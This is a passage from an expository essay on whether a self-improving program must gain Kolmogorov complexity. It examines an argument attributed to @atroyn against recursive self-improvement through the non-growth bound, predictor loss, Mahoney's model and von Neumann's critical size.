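# Does recursive self-improvement require rising Kolmogorov complexity?

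## Description length, predictors and self-modifying programs

In recursive self-improvement, a program writes a better program, which writes a better one still, and so on. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If program A runs with no input and writes program B, and B predicts the same stream of observations better than A does, must B have higher Kolmogorov complexity than A?

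The Twitter user @atroyn argued that recursive self-improvement requires rising Kolmogorov complexity, and concluded that it is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* reproduces most of the thread. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what "shortest description" and "better" mean. The word "complexity" is also misleading. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that it calls to mind an enormous machine full of gears, which has little to do with the mathematical quantity.

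### The length of the shortest program

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer, given the right instructions. Ray Solomonoff, who came to the idea in the early 1960s while working on a theory of prediction, wrote that every machine V has a fixed string v, which he called the "translation instructions". Given v followed by any input, the universal machine does exactly what V does with that input. Any general-purpose programming language can act as a universal machine if the computer has unlimited memory.

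Fix one such machine and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and stop:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p. The program receives nothing else, so everything needed to rebuild x must be inside it. Texts, images and programs are all strings of bits once they sit on a disk, so all of them have a K. (Many authors add a rule that no valid program may be the beginning of a longer valid one, so that the machine can tell where a program ends. This "prefix" version of K comes out slightly larger than the plain one.)

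A million zeros and a million coin flips take up the same space on a disk, but their Kolmogorov complexities differ greatly. The zeros have a tiny complexity because a program to print them needs only a print instruction and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 binary digits to write. The shortest program for the coin flips almost certainly has to contain the whole record, so their complexity is about a million bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, make a similar comparison with 10,000 ones and add the example of π. Its digits look random, but a short program computes them, and the complexity of the first n bits grows only with the logarithm of n.

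The "almost certainly" follows from counting programs. A program outputs at most one string, and there are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits (at most 2ᵐ⁻¹ + … + 2 + 1). Shortening a million-bit string by more than 20 bits requires a program of fewer than 999,980 bits, and such programs can produce less than one in 2²⁰ of the million-bit strings, which is less than one in a million. Nearly every string therefore has no description more than a few bits shorter than itself. Compression software is useful only because the files people keep are so untypical.

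K also depends on the choice of U. Suppose the shortest Java program for x is 5,000 bits long. A programmer can write a Java interpreter in LISP and feed it those 5,000 bits. The LISP complexity of x is therefore at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction, so the values of K for any two such languages differ by at most a constant. This is why theorems about K are nearly always stated "up to an additive constant".

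Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess about the size of the constant. He doubted that anyone could choose one language non-arbitrarily, but he expected the reasonable candidates to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A disagreement of that size is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but it may be as large as the difference between two small programs. Bauwens and colleagues also mention that the plain version of K takes only even values on some universal machines and only odd values on others, so a small gap on one machine can close or reverse on another. A claim that one object is more complex than another is therefore meaningful only when the gap is much larger than the constant.

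### Why no program computes K

K(x) can't always be found by running every program, shortest first, to see which ones print x, because some programs never stop. The list of programs to try is finite, since a program that simply contains x sets an upper limit on the length. But telling, for every program, whether it will ever stop is known as the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program solves it. However long we wait, a program that is still running might stop later or might never stop. For example, a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have been unable to determine whether one does since the eighteenth century.

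The same thing happens on a small scale in the search for K(x). Suppose the search has found a 900-bit program for x, and the only shorter candidate not yet ruled out is an 850-bit program that is still running after a year. It may print x tomorrow, or it may never print anything. Until someone determines whether it prints x, K(x) could be either 850 or 900 bits.

No program can compute K, even by a method that avoids the search, and Grünwald and Vitányi give a short proof. Suppose some program did compute K, and a second program used it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. If the second program, including the K-calculator, takes 10,000 bits, writing the target number into it adds about 40 bits. A program of roughly 10,040 bits would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction,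 so the K-calculator cannot exist. The argument rules out a calculator of any size, because writing down a target of m bits takes only about 2 log₂ m bits and m can always be made larger. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) also records that a device able to compute K would solve the halting problem, and vice versa.

K can be approximated from above but not from below. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a procedure that runs all the candidate programs for t steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed x, then raises t and repeats. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but no computable test can show that it has done so. Anyone can show that an object is simple by producing a short program for it, but one can prove that a particular object is complex in only finitely many cases, whatever consistent set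 of axioms one starts from.

### A program's text and the function it computes

A program is a string, so K applies to its text, but two programs with very different texts can do the same thing. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 needs only a few dozen bits in a suitable language. Inserting a million coin flips into its source code, behind an instruction that makes the machine skip them, raises the complexity of the text to about a million bits without changing any of the predictor's answers.

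For predictors, the sensible measure is the complexity of the function, meaning the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions on every input. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses K in this sense when he compares a predictor with the sequences it fails on, and the reply to @atroyn also refers to the complexity of a function from observations to predictions. By this measure, the padded program and the plain one have the same complexity.

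Padding can make a program's text more complex than its function by any amount. The function can be more complex than the text by at most a constant, because adding a fixed instruction to run the described program turns a description of the text into a description of the function. The two complexities are equal up to a constant when the program is already the shortest for its function. Its text is then incompressible, since a shorter description of the text would yield a shorter program for the same function. *Noncomputable Spectral Sets* includes the result that the set of shortest programs is not computable, so no general procedure can determine whether a given program has a shorter equivalent.

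Programmers often exploit the difference between a program's text and its function. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of computer viruses that escape detection by rewriting their own code with each copy while keeping the same underlying algorithm.

### Predictors and log loss

Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits and returns one bit, its guess at what comes next. A program that fails to return an answer for some strings does not qualify. Many predictors return a probability instead of a single guess, and these are usually scored by log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the outcome that occurred, its loss on that observation is log₂(1/p) bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces this quantity under its older names,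 self-information and surprisal.

A predictor that gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 loses 0.152 bits. One that gives it 0.5, as an uninformed predictor would for a coin flip, loses exactly 1 bit. A confident mistake leads to a larger loss, 3.32 bits at a probability of 0.1 and infinite at zero. Losses add up over a sequence, so after a thousand observations a predictor that always gave the true outcome 0.9 has lost 152 bits, and one that always gave it 0.5 has lost 1,000. The first is the better predictor of that sequence, where "better" means only that its total loss is lower.

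A predictor's loss depends on which observations one scores. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a predictor that assigns heads a probability of 0.9 on every flip loses 0.152 bits on each head and 3.32 on each tail, an average of 0.469. On a coin with the opposite bias, the same predictor loses an average of about 3 bits per flip, far more than the 1 bit it would lose by assigning heads 0.5.

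In the biased coin example, the data are far more complex than the program that predicts them. By a formula that Grünwald and Vitányi state, a record of a million flips has a complexity of about 469,000 bits, which is the average loss times the number of flips. The two match because a good predictor can be used to compress the record, and the higher the probability it gave to a flip's outcome, the fewer bits are needed to store that flip. The predictor itself is a very short program, since it outputs the same number for every flip.

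### Seeds, successors and closed systems

Much software modifies itself without improving, as the viruses do. Yampolskiy separately classes software that tunes itself within a fixed design, where gains tend to run out. He gives the example of an optimising compiler applied to its own source code, which might become 20 per cent more efficient on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second, then stop changing after a few more. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a process that can replace the original algorithm with a quite different one, several times, with each version better than the last at producing improvements.

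The program that starts such a process is the seed, or "seed AI" in much of the literature. A successor is a program that the seed or a later program writes to replace itself. Yampolskiy also reports a formal version by Matt Mahoney, in which each program prints the next when given one reserved input. P₁ prints P₂, P₂ prints P₃ and so on without end, and each program must do better than the one before at a fixed goal. Prediction fits this scheme if the goal is low loss.

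The term "recursive self-improvement" is now often used more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines it on his weblog as "when AI systems help train their successors", which allows for human engineers, new data and new hardware. In Mahoney's chain, each program comes only from the previous one.

A closed system is a deterministic program that receives no data and no random bits after it starts. *Complexity and Intelligence* explicitly excepts any system with a source of true randomness. A program that plays a board game against itself is closed if it shuffles with a pseudorandom generator whose seed is in its code. It becomes open if it reads a web page or uses electrical noise to shuffle. A program that learns from a stored dataset is closed if the dataset is part of the program, and the data then count towards the program's length. If the data arrive later, the system is open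 and they do not count.

A makes predictions and also writes B, so the shortest program for its predictions alone might not write B. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* addresses this by defining K(A) as the length of the shortest program that reproduces all of A's behaviour. With Mahoney's reserved input, A is then a single function whose values include both its predictions and the text of B, and the question is whether B can have lower loss than A without K(B) exceeding K(A).

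## The argument that a program cannot write a better predictor than itself

@atroyn's answer was that B cannot: lower loss always takes a longer shortest program, and A has no way to write one. The handle belongs to Anton Troynikov, according to hunted.space's *Anton Troynikov*. FAI's *Anton Troynikov* (2025), a short biography from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes an engineer and founder who has worked in robotics and computer vision. With its steps numbered, the argument quoted in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* goes like this:

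1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the state of the world from the available information.
2. A program that predicts better has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than one that predicts worse.
3. No program can write a program whose Kolmogorov complexity is higher than its own.
4. Recursive self-improvement requires a program that writes a better predictor than itself.
5. By step 2 the successor would need a higher complexity, and by step 3 it cannot have one, so recursive self-improvement is impossible.

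Steps 1 and 4 are definitions, and step 2 is an assumption. Troynikov defends the assumption by saying that if a shorter program predicted as well as p₁, then p₁'s complexity would not have been the minimum for that level of intelligence. This defense works only if p₁ is already the shortest program that predicts as accurately as it does, which he does not show. Step 3 is nearly a theorem, although Troynikov never states it separately. He writes that self-improvement requires p₁ to output a p₂ with k₂ > k₁ (his k is K in this report), and calls that a contradiction.

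### The non-growth bound

Step 3 is true up to a constant, and the proof is short. Suppose p₁ runs without input, writes the program p₂ and stops. Take the shortest description of p₁, which is K(p₁) bits long, and put a fixed instruction in front of it: rebuild p₁, run it, and output what it writes. This combined program outputs p₂, so the shortest program for p₂ can't be any longer:

K(p₂) ≤ K(p₁) + c

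Here c is the length of the instruction, which is the same for every p₁ and p₂ because it refers to neither. If the instruction takes 200 bits and p₁ has a complexity of 10,000 bits, p₂ has a complexity of at most 10,200 bits, however long its text is.

How p₁ arrives at p₂ makes no difference. *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms (one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth), makes them compete for a set number of generations and prints the winner. The winner may look far more intricate than anything in the first generation, but its complexity is no higher than the program's, give or take the constant, because running the program produces it. The system would no longer be closed if someone outside the simulation made a few million random changes to it. The complexity would then rise sharply, because a description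 of the result would have to list the changes.

The bound applies to a program's whole output, and one part of that output can be far more complex than the whole. For example, a short program can print every string of a million bits, nearly all of which have a complexity of about a million bits. But a short program can't print just one of these complex strings and stop, because it would have to contain the information that singles the string out. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point about the universe, which might take only 500 bits to generate from the laws of physics, while the Earth alone would take far more because a program would also have to locate it. So a closed system may well have programs more complex than itself in its memory, but to hand control to one of them it needs a rule for picking that program out, and any such rule is also a description of the program.

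Without the constant, step 3 is false. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample in June 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes his message. A machine outputs a copy of itself that differs only in having a model number one higher. It has infinitely many descendants, all different. Only finitely many machines can have a complexity as low as the first one's, so some descendant must be more complex than the first, and some machine in the line must have written one more complex than itself.

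### A million generations

Complexity can therefore creep up along a chain of successors. Applying the bound one generation at a time would allow c new bits at each step, or about 200 million bits over a million generations if c is 200. A loop gives a much tighter limit. Describe the seed P₁, then add an instruction to run the current program, replace it with the program it writes, and repeat until the n-th program appears. The instruction is the same length however long the chain is, and only the number n has to change:

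K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

The number 1,000,000 takes 20 binary digits, plus about 10 bits to mark where it ends. A million generations therefore add about 30 bits plus the constant, and a billion add about 40. To gain a million bits this way, a chain would need roughly 2^1,000,000 generations. De Blanc's machines show that the limit can't be much lower in general, because anyone can read n off the n-th machine, so its complexity is at least K(n) minus a constant.

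The constant also weakens Troynikov's conclusion. Suppose step 2 is right and each improvement raises complexity by one bit, the minimum possible. If c is 500 bits, a chain could run to a little over 500 programs before it exceeded the bound. It follows only that improvement must stop at some point, but Troynikov concludes that it can't start.

### Text, behaviour and predictions

The derivation above used the complexity of a program's text, but a similar one works for the complexity of its whole behaviour, including what it prints on the reserved input. A fixed instruction can run the shortest program that behaves as P₁ does on every input, give it the reserved input, collect the text of P₂, and pass all further inputs to P₂. The combination behaves exactly like P₂, so P₂'s whole behaviour is at most a constant more complex than P₁'s. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity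 and recursive self improvement* states the bound in this form.

There is no such bound for the predictions alone. Suppose the observations are the digits, in order, of a table of eight million random bits. P₁ contains the table but doesn't use it to make predictions. It always predicts 0 and is wrong about half the time. On the reserved input, P₁ prints P₂, which looks up each digit in the table and makes no mistakes until the table runs out. P₁'s predictions have a complexity of a few dozen bits, while P₂'s have a complexity of about eight million bits because they contain the whole table.

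The texts of P₁ and P₂ still satisfy the bound, since P₂ contains the same table as P₁ and not much else. Their whole behaviours satisfy it too, because P₁'s output on the reserved input includes the table.

So Troynikov needs "complexity" in step 3 to mean the complexity of the text or of the whole behaviour. If it means the same in step 2, that step compares a program's predictive ability with a measure that includes everything the program stores and never uses. By that measure, P₁ has a complexity of about eight million bits, yet it predicts no better than chance. If "complexity" in step 2 means the complexity of the predictions alone, steps 2 and 3 are about different quantities and no contradiction follows.

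### Mahoney's model of a self-improving program

The claim in step 3 dates back to at least 2008. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked the SL4 list whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, meaning a simulated environment whose agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and an external fitness function selects among them. He also ruled out simulations whose agents receive outside information about how to improve.

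Mahoney listed arguments on both sides. In favour, he wrote that humans improve themselves by studying and practising, though he added that this is arguably not recursive self-improvement. He expected computers to match the brain's computing power within a few decades, after which upgrading the hardware should be enough to raise machine intelligence. He also noted that evolution used about 10⁷ bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn 10⁹ bits. A person can therefore learn about a hundred times as much information as the genetic code contains, and Mahoney took this to mean that cognitive limits do not prevent humans from understanding their own code.

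His first argument against recursive self-improvement was that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, which is step 3 without the constant. His second was that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. He added that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200, and that he knew of no model of recursive self-improvement in humans, animals, machines or software that did not rely on evolution. These added remarks describe the state of research in 2008, whereas the first two arguments, if sound, would hold permanently.

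Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, presents a version of the second argument as a proof. Let R₁ be a program that cannot solve some problem, and suppose it rewrites its code and can then solve it. The rewriting could have been part of the solution process, so R₁ could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this kind of reasoning to saying that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. A program can solve a problem in the first sense if it answers correctly when asked now, and in the second if it would eventually answer correctly when left to rewrite itself first. The program with the unused table can predict the digits in the second sense but not the first, without contradiction.

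In September 2008 Mahoney told the list that he had written a self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", and drafted a paper with a formal definition of self-improvement. Yampolskiy summarises the definition. A goal is a function G that scores every number a program might print. A program takes a time limit t as input, and its output counts as 0 if it has not finished after t steps. The program has the goal G if more time never lowers its score and always eventually raises it. A second program improves on the first if both have the goal G and the second scores higher at some time limit, subject to a further condition about longer limits. The seed is self-improving if every program in the chain it starts, with −1 as the reserved input, improves on the one before.

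A program of this kind is easy to write. Let the score be the number printed, with higher scores better. P₁ prints t + 1, P₂ prints t + 2, and so on. On input −1, each program prints a copy of itself with its stored number raised by one. These are de Blanc's machines with a goal added. Each program scores higher than the one before at every time limit long enough to finish printing, and the scores increase without bound.

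Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's proof that the algorithmic complexity of the n-th program is at most of order log n. This is the same bound as for the n-th successor, with the seed's complexity absorbed into the constant, so it does not restrict how much information the seed starts with. Yampolskiy infers that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. That follows if knowledge means bits of Kolmogorov complexity, but it does not limit performance to small gains, since the number-printing programs improve forever while their complexity grows with log n. Those programs meet the definition, although printing big numbers is not a useful goal and has nothing to do with prediction.

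Mahoney soon saw that the definition was too broad. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes an exchange in which Denis objected that a program has no real boundary with its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Mahoney agreed and conceded that, by his own definitions, a self-improving program was no different from any simple program whose score would rise given more time.

He then informally described self-improvement as using no external information "not available at the start". The agents must know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test whether they or their offspring are getting closer to it. Books on how to write books might count, as might the computer-aided design of faster computers and the genetic engineering of humans for larger brains. Machine learning, human education, evolution and economic development would not. Education does not qualify because the teacher and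 the student have different goals, and evolution does not because it favours competitive fitness while animals want to eat and have sex.

The non-growth bound holds only for closed systems, so the argument needs some such restriction. But Mahoney's examples do not fit that restriction well. Engineers who design faster chips measure how the chips behave, and genetic engineers would have to find out what a changed gene does. Both use information that was not available at the start.

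### A version based on the halting problem

*Complexity and Intelligence* discusses a version of the argument that replaces prediction with mathematical ability. No program can solve the halting problem in general, but one might solve it for all programs up to a certain size, and that size could measure its ability.

A solver can correctly decide whether every program stops only up to a certain program size. A theorem limits that size to the solver's own complexity plus a small constant. The proof constructs a program that contains the solver, uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. The solver must fail on this program, which is only slightly longer than the solver's own shortest description. According to the argument, a closed system cannot raise its complexity, so it cannot raise its mathematical ability either and needs a stream of information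 from outside to improve.

The theorem only sets a ceiling on what a program of a given complexity can do. *Complexity and Intelligence* predicts that a Turing machine with 500 states would get nowhere near solving the halting problem for all machines of up to 500 states, and that solving it for all machines of up to 50 states would be astonishing. A solver that starts far below its ceiling can improve a great deal without becoming more complex. Raising the ceiling does not by itself improve a program, because a program can gain complexity by storing random bits that are useless for mathematics.

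### Von Neumann's critical size

The mathematician John von Neumann thought about machines that build machines in the late 1940s, before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity. Artificial machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, yet living things reproduce and have evolved into more complicated forms. He concluded that an automaton with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only simpler automata, but one above that size can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process "can become explosive".

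Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote these passages from the 1966 edition of his work. They also quote his explanation of complexity, which he called "complication". He explicitly meant "the potentiality to do things" rather than how involved the object is. A machine is complicated in this sense if it can do very difficult things.

This is why von Neumann could say, without contradicting the non-growth bound, that automata build more complex automata. An automaton may build another that can do far more, even though the second's shortest description is at most a constant longer than the first's. The bound has no critical size and applies equally to a program of one line and one of a billion lines.

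Von Neumann connected his threshold with self-reproduction. He worked out that a self-reproducing automaton needs two parts, a machine and a tape that describes the machine. The machine builds what the tape describes, then copies the tape and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the machine copies the tape without interpreting it, the tape does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, without end. Programs can do the same, and programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine.

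Zhang and colleagues apply the threshold to language models. They suggest that a model can keep improving itself only if it can obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever part of itself it is improving. They call a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation "introspection". Using Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can obtain its own text and compute with it, they construct a program that runs its own source code inside a simulated machine. This proves that introspective programs exist but, as they acknowledge, does not show that any language model is one. They judge that present models have only "quasi-introspection", and say this judgment is based on the models' architecture and does not follow from the theorem alone.

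Zhang and colleagues base part of their case on evidence that self-improvement in language models tends to stall. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains level off after a few rounds. Models that revise their reasoning without outside feedback often make it worse. A threshold for introspection would explain this, but so would a model's inability to judge which of its answers are better. Zhang and colleagues also discuss model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose diversity from one generation to the next, and interpret it as a fall in the entropy or Kolmogorov complexity of the training data. Model collapse resembles von Neumann's degenerative case, but they treat it as a separate problem that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

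Zhang and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity cautiously. They write that the minimum description length of a self-reproducing automaton could quantify von Neumann's threshold, but they do not assume that such a number exists for language models. For ordinary software the number would be tiny, since a quine in Python fits on one line. They would probably not count a quine, though. They point out that copying a file depends on an operating system outside the file, and a quine depends on an interpreter in the same way. Still, it is hard to see how a threshold measured by description length could separate self-improving programs from other programs.

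### Hall on the bootstrap fallacy and the complexity barrier

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes a widespread view among AI researchers that a machine cannot improve itself endlessly. Its supporters call the contrary belief the "bootstrap fallacy". They point to half a century of learning systems that were supposed to improve themselves, all of which stalled at a disappointingly low level. The usual examples are AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat that worked well at first and then, in the phrase Hall uses, "ran out of steam". Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, met the same limit.

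Hall also discusses the "complexity barrier", which he says was von Neumann's term for what self-improving machines would have to overcome, but he does not mean Kolmogorov complexity. The ceiling on complexity he describes in Eurisko or genetic programming is the amount of useful structure a search can build before there are too many possibilities to explore. A faster search or a better way of narrowing the possibilities could raise this ceiling, but neither would affect the non-growth bound.

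Hall asks whether there is a level of capability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this level "universality", by analogy with the universal machine. He gives three arguments against it:

- No animal shows it. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and human learning also settles down after childhood.
- Attempts to build such systems have failed.
- Every learning system needs a bias towards some kinds of answer, and a bias strong enough to make learning fast also makes it narrow.

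On the other side, Hall points out that Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction finds any regularity in any string. No program can carry it out exactly, but he sees no barrier to better and better approximations, and he thinks this rules out any theorem that progress must stop at a fixed level. (Legg's theorem, that powerful general predictors must be long, does limit what a closed system can do here.) He also argues that evolution builds structures by search, as AM did, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he concludes that there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it.

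Hall is most convinced by an argument about the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memories, get stuck in their ways and die, but he sees no upper limit on what science as a whole can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it. But scientists spend much of their time making observations, so the community is an open system, and its success does not show what a closed program could do.

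Hall did not expect self-improvement to be sudden. He thought self-improvement without limit would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and he predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

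## Whether a better predictor must be longer

In step 2 of his argument, Troynikov claims that a program that predicts better has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than one that predicts worse. He has no theorem for this, but a very similar-sounding statement is true.

Fix a finite stream of observations and a way to score predictions on it. Let Kmin(L) be the lowest complexity of any program whose loss on that stream is at most L:

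Kmin(L) = min { K(p) : loss(p) ≤ L }

As L falls, Kmin(L) either stays the same or rises. Every program that loses at most 50 bits also loses at most 100, so the shortest program that loses at most 100 bits can't be longer than the shortest one that loses at most 50.

How fast Kmin rises as loss falls depends on the data. For a million coin flips scored by log loss, a predictor that always gives a probability of 0.5 needs a few dozen bits of program and loses 1,000,000 bits. A predictor that stores the first 300,000 flips loses only 700,000 bits, but its program is about 300,000 bits longer. Almost certainly, no program does much better. A predictor p with total loss L can be used to compress the flips to about K(p) + L bits, and random flips almost certainly don't compress, so K(p) + L must be at least about a million. Reducing the loss by one bit therefore requires about one more bit of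 program. By contrast, a program of perhaps a thousand bits can compute the first million binary digits of π and predict them with no loss, so for that data Kmin hardly rises at all.

*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) uses a similar trade-off. It describes data with a model, which is a set of strings that includes the data, and a number that picks the data out of the set. A description is optimal if it is the shortest possible for a model of a given size. The size of the model corresponds to K(p), and the length of the number to the loss.

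### The shortest form of a predictor and the shortest predictor that good

Kmin(L) is a minimum, and a program with loss L can have any complexity above it. Suppose Kmin(100) is 1,000 bits and Kmin(50) is 1,200. A program with a loss of 100 might have a complexity of 5,000 bits, and its successor might have a loss of 50 and a complexity of 1,200. The successor is better and much simpler, even though Kmin is higher at the lower loss.

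Step 2 is true of a program p₁ only if p₁ lies on the size-loss frontier, meaning that no program of equal or lower complexity has lower loss. Any program that predicts better than a frontier program must therefore be more complex than it. If p₁ is off the frontier, a better predictor need not be more complex.

Troynikov defends step 2 by saying that k₁ was supposed to be the minimum for p₁'s level of intelligence, but this omits the condition above. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies that k₁ is the minimum for p₁ itself. It is the length of the shortest program that makes exactly p₁'s predictions, including its mistakes. A predictor that makes different mistakes can be equally accurate overall and have a much shorter program. Troynikov defines k as the length of the shortest program for a particular predictor, then treats it as the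 length of the shortest program for any equally good predictor.

### A thrown ball

The same commenter suggests comparing two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One interpolates between a hundred data points, and the other uses a parabola. Drexel University's *Linear Interpolation* gives the ball's height at time t as y₀ + v₀t − ½gt², where y₀ is the starting height, v₀ the starting upward speed and g the acceleration due to gravity.

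Suppose, for example, that someone throws the ball straight up at 16.2 metres per second. Lunar gravity is about 1.62 metres per second squared, so the ball rises 81 metres and comes down after 20 seconds. An instrument measures its height every 0.2 seconds, to the nearest millimetre, with a random error of up to 10 centimetres either way. P₁ stores the hundred measurements and calculates the height at a given time by drawing a straight line between the two nearest ones. P₂ stores only y₀, v₀ and g, chosen so that the parabola fits the measurements as closely as possible.

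| | P₁ (interpolation) | P₂ (law of motion) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored | 100 heights of 17 bits | 3 numbers of 20 bits |
| Instructions | about 200 bits | about 200 bits |
| Length of text | about 1,900 bits | about 260 bits |
| Complexity | at least about 765 bits | at most about 260 bits |
| Typical error | about 5 cm | about 1 cm |

P₁'s complexity is lower than the length of its text because the heights follow a rule that a shorter program could use, but the measurement errors follow no rule. Each error takes one of 201 values, which is 7.65 bits of information, and a program that makes P₁'s predictions has to reproduce all hundred errors. These errors also make P₁ less accurate than P₂, which averages most of them out by fitting one curve to the hundred measurements.

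P₁ could write P₂ itself if it had a few hundred more bits of instructions, either for fitting a parabola or for trying short formulas until one fits. It needs no new measurements, so the system is closed. P₂ predicts better than the program that wrote it and is also simpler.

A gap of 500 bits could disappear if complexity were defined with a different universal machine, but the gap grows with the number of measurements. With 10,000 measurements, P₁ would have a complexity of at least 76,500 bits, while P₂ would still need three numbers and one formula.

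The commenter gives two more cases in which a more complex program predicts worse than a simpler one. In the first, two rigid projectiles are about to collide in a vacuum. A program that contains an atom-level description of one projectile and nothing about the other predicts worse than a program that contains the mass, position and velocity of each, because the extra detail is irrelevant. In the second, a program is more complex because it includes several megabytes of false data, which make its predictions worse.

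### When the seed is on the frontier

Another commenter reads Troynikov more charitably, taking p₁ to be the shortest program with a loss of at most x. A program with a lower loss then can't be shorter. It could be the same length if p₁ is not the best program of its size, but placing p₁ on the frontier rules that out. On this reading, step 2 doesn't cover every pair of programs, so the objection about the ball doesn't apply.

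"Complexity" must now cover everything in the seed, because the non-growth bound, which limits how complex a program's output can be, does not hold for predictions alone. The program that stores a table of random digits and never uses it is not on this frontier, because another program of about the same complexity uses the table to predict perfectly. A seed on the frontier has no unused information of this kind.

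If P₁ is on the frontier and P₂ predicts better, P₂ is more complex than P₁. By the non-growth bound, P₂ is more complex by at most the constant c:

K(P₁) < K(P₂) ≤ K(P₁) + c

Troynikov's contradiction would follow if c were zero. Since it isn't, the seed can improve by as much as c extra bits allow. If c is 200, the improvement on a million coin flips is at most about 200 bits of loss out of a million. On data with a hidden rule, the same 200 bits might remove nearly all the loss, if the shortest program that computes the rule is only a little longer than the seed.

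The drawback of the charitable reading is that a frontier program must already predict at least as well as the distant descendants of any somewhat shorter seed. For any seed, the program "let the seed write its successor, then predict with the successor" predicts exactly as well as the successor. It is only a constant longer than the seed, since it adds just a fixed instruction. The same construction works for a seed of 9,500 bits that improves itself for a million generations. A program that runs the whole chain and predicts with the last member needs the seed's 9,500 bits, about 30 for the number of generations and perhaps 200 for the instruction, or about 9,730 in all. A frontier program of 10,000 bits must do at least as well as that program, so it predicts at least as well as the millionth descendant of every 9,500-bit seed.

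A frontier program therefore already has almost all the gain that self-improvement could bring to a closed program of its size, so Troynikov's conclusion nearly holds for it. A commenter in the same thread suggests that a minimum-complexity predictor might carry out what we would call recursive self-improvement while computing each prediction. It might also take an extremely long time over each one, since Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time.

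The non-growth bound implies that no closed seed can produce a successor with a lower loss than the best program whose complexity is at most c bits above the seed's. How much the seed can improve within this limit depends on how far it is from the frontier.

### Where a real seed would lie

The commenter who brings up the frontier doubts that a seed AI written by people would be on it, and thinks that even its successor might not be. Counting programs supports this doubt. There are about 2^10,000 programs of 10,000 bits, and only those that tie for the lowest loss among all programs of that complexity or less are on the frontier. Programmers don't aim for the frontier, since they reuse libraries written for other purposes, keep features that nobody needs, and prefer code that a colleague can read.

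To confirm that a predictor is the best possible for its complexity, researchers would have to show that no program of equal or lower complexity predicts better. They could not do this, because some of the candidates will still be running when the researchers stop waiting, and they cannot rule those out.

Training isn't designed to reach the frontier either. It lowers the loss of a network whose size the developers have fixed in advance. The complexity of the trained network is at most that of the recipe for making it, which consists of the training code, the data, the random starting weights and the number of training steps. The recipe for a network trained for 137,482 steps differs from the recipe for the same network trained for 1,000,000 steps only in the number of steps, and 1,000,000 is easier to describe. If the loss was still falling, the later network is better, and its recipe isn't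 any longer. The earlier network was therefore off the frontier, unless it had some description much shorter than its recipe. The same is true whenever developers get a better network just by training for longer.

It would be surprising if either method produced a frontier program by accident. Troynikov's argument works only if the seed is on the frontier or within a few hundred bits of it, and neither he nor his defenders in the thread give a reason to expect that.

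### Complexity without ability

In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a program must gain Kolmogorov complexity to become more capable. He thought the argument appealed to people because "complexity" sounds impressive, so when they learn that a closed system can't gain complexity in the mathematical sense, they conclude that it can't become more impressive.

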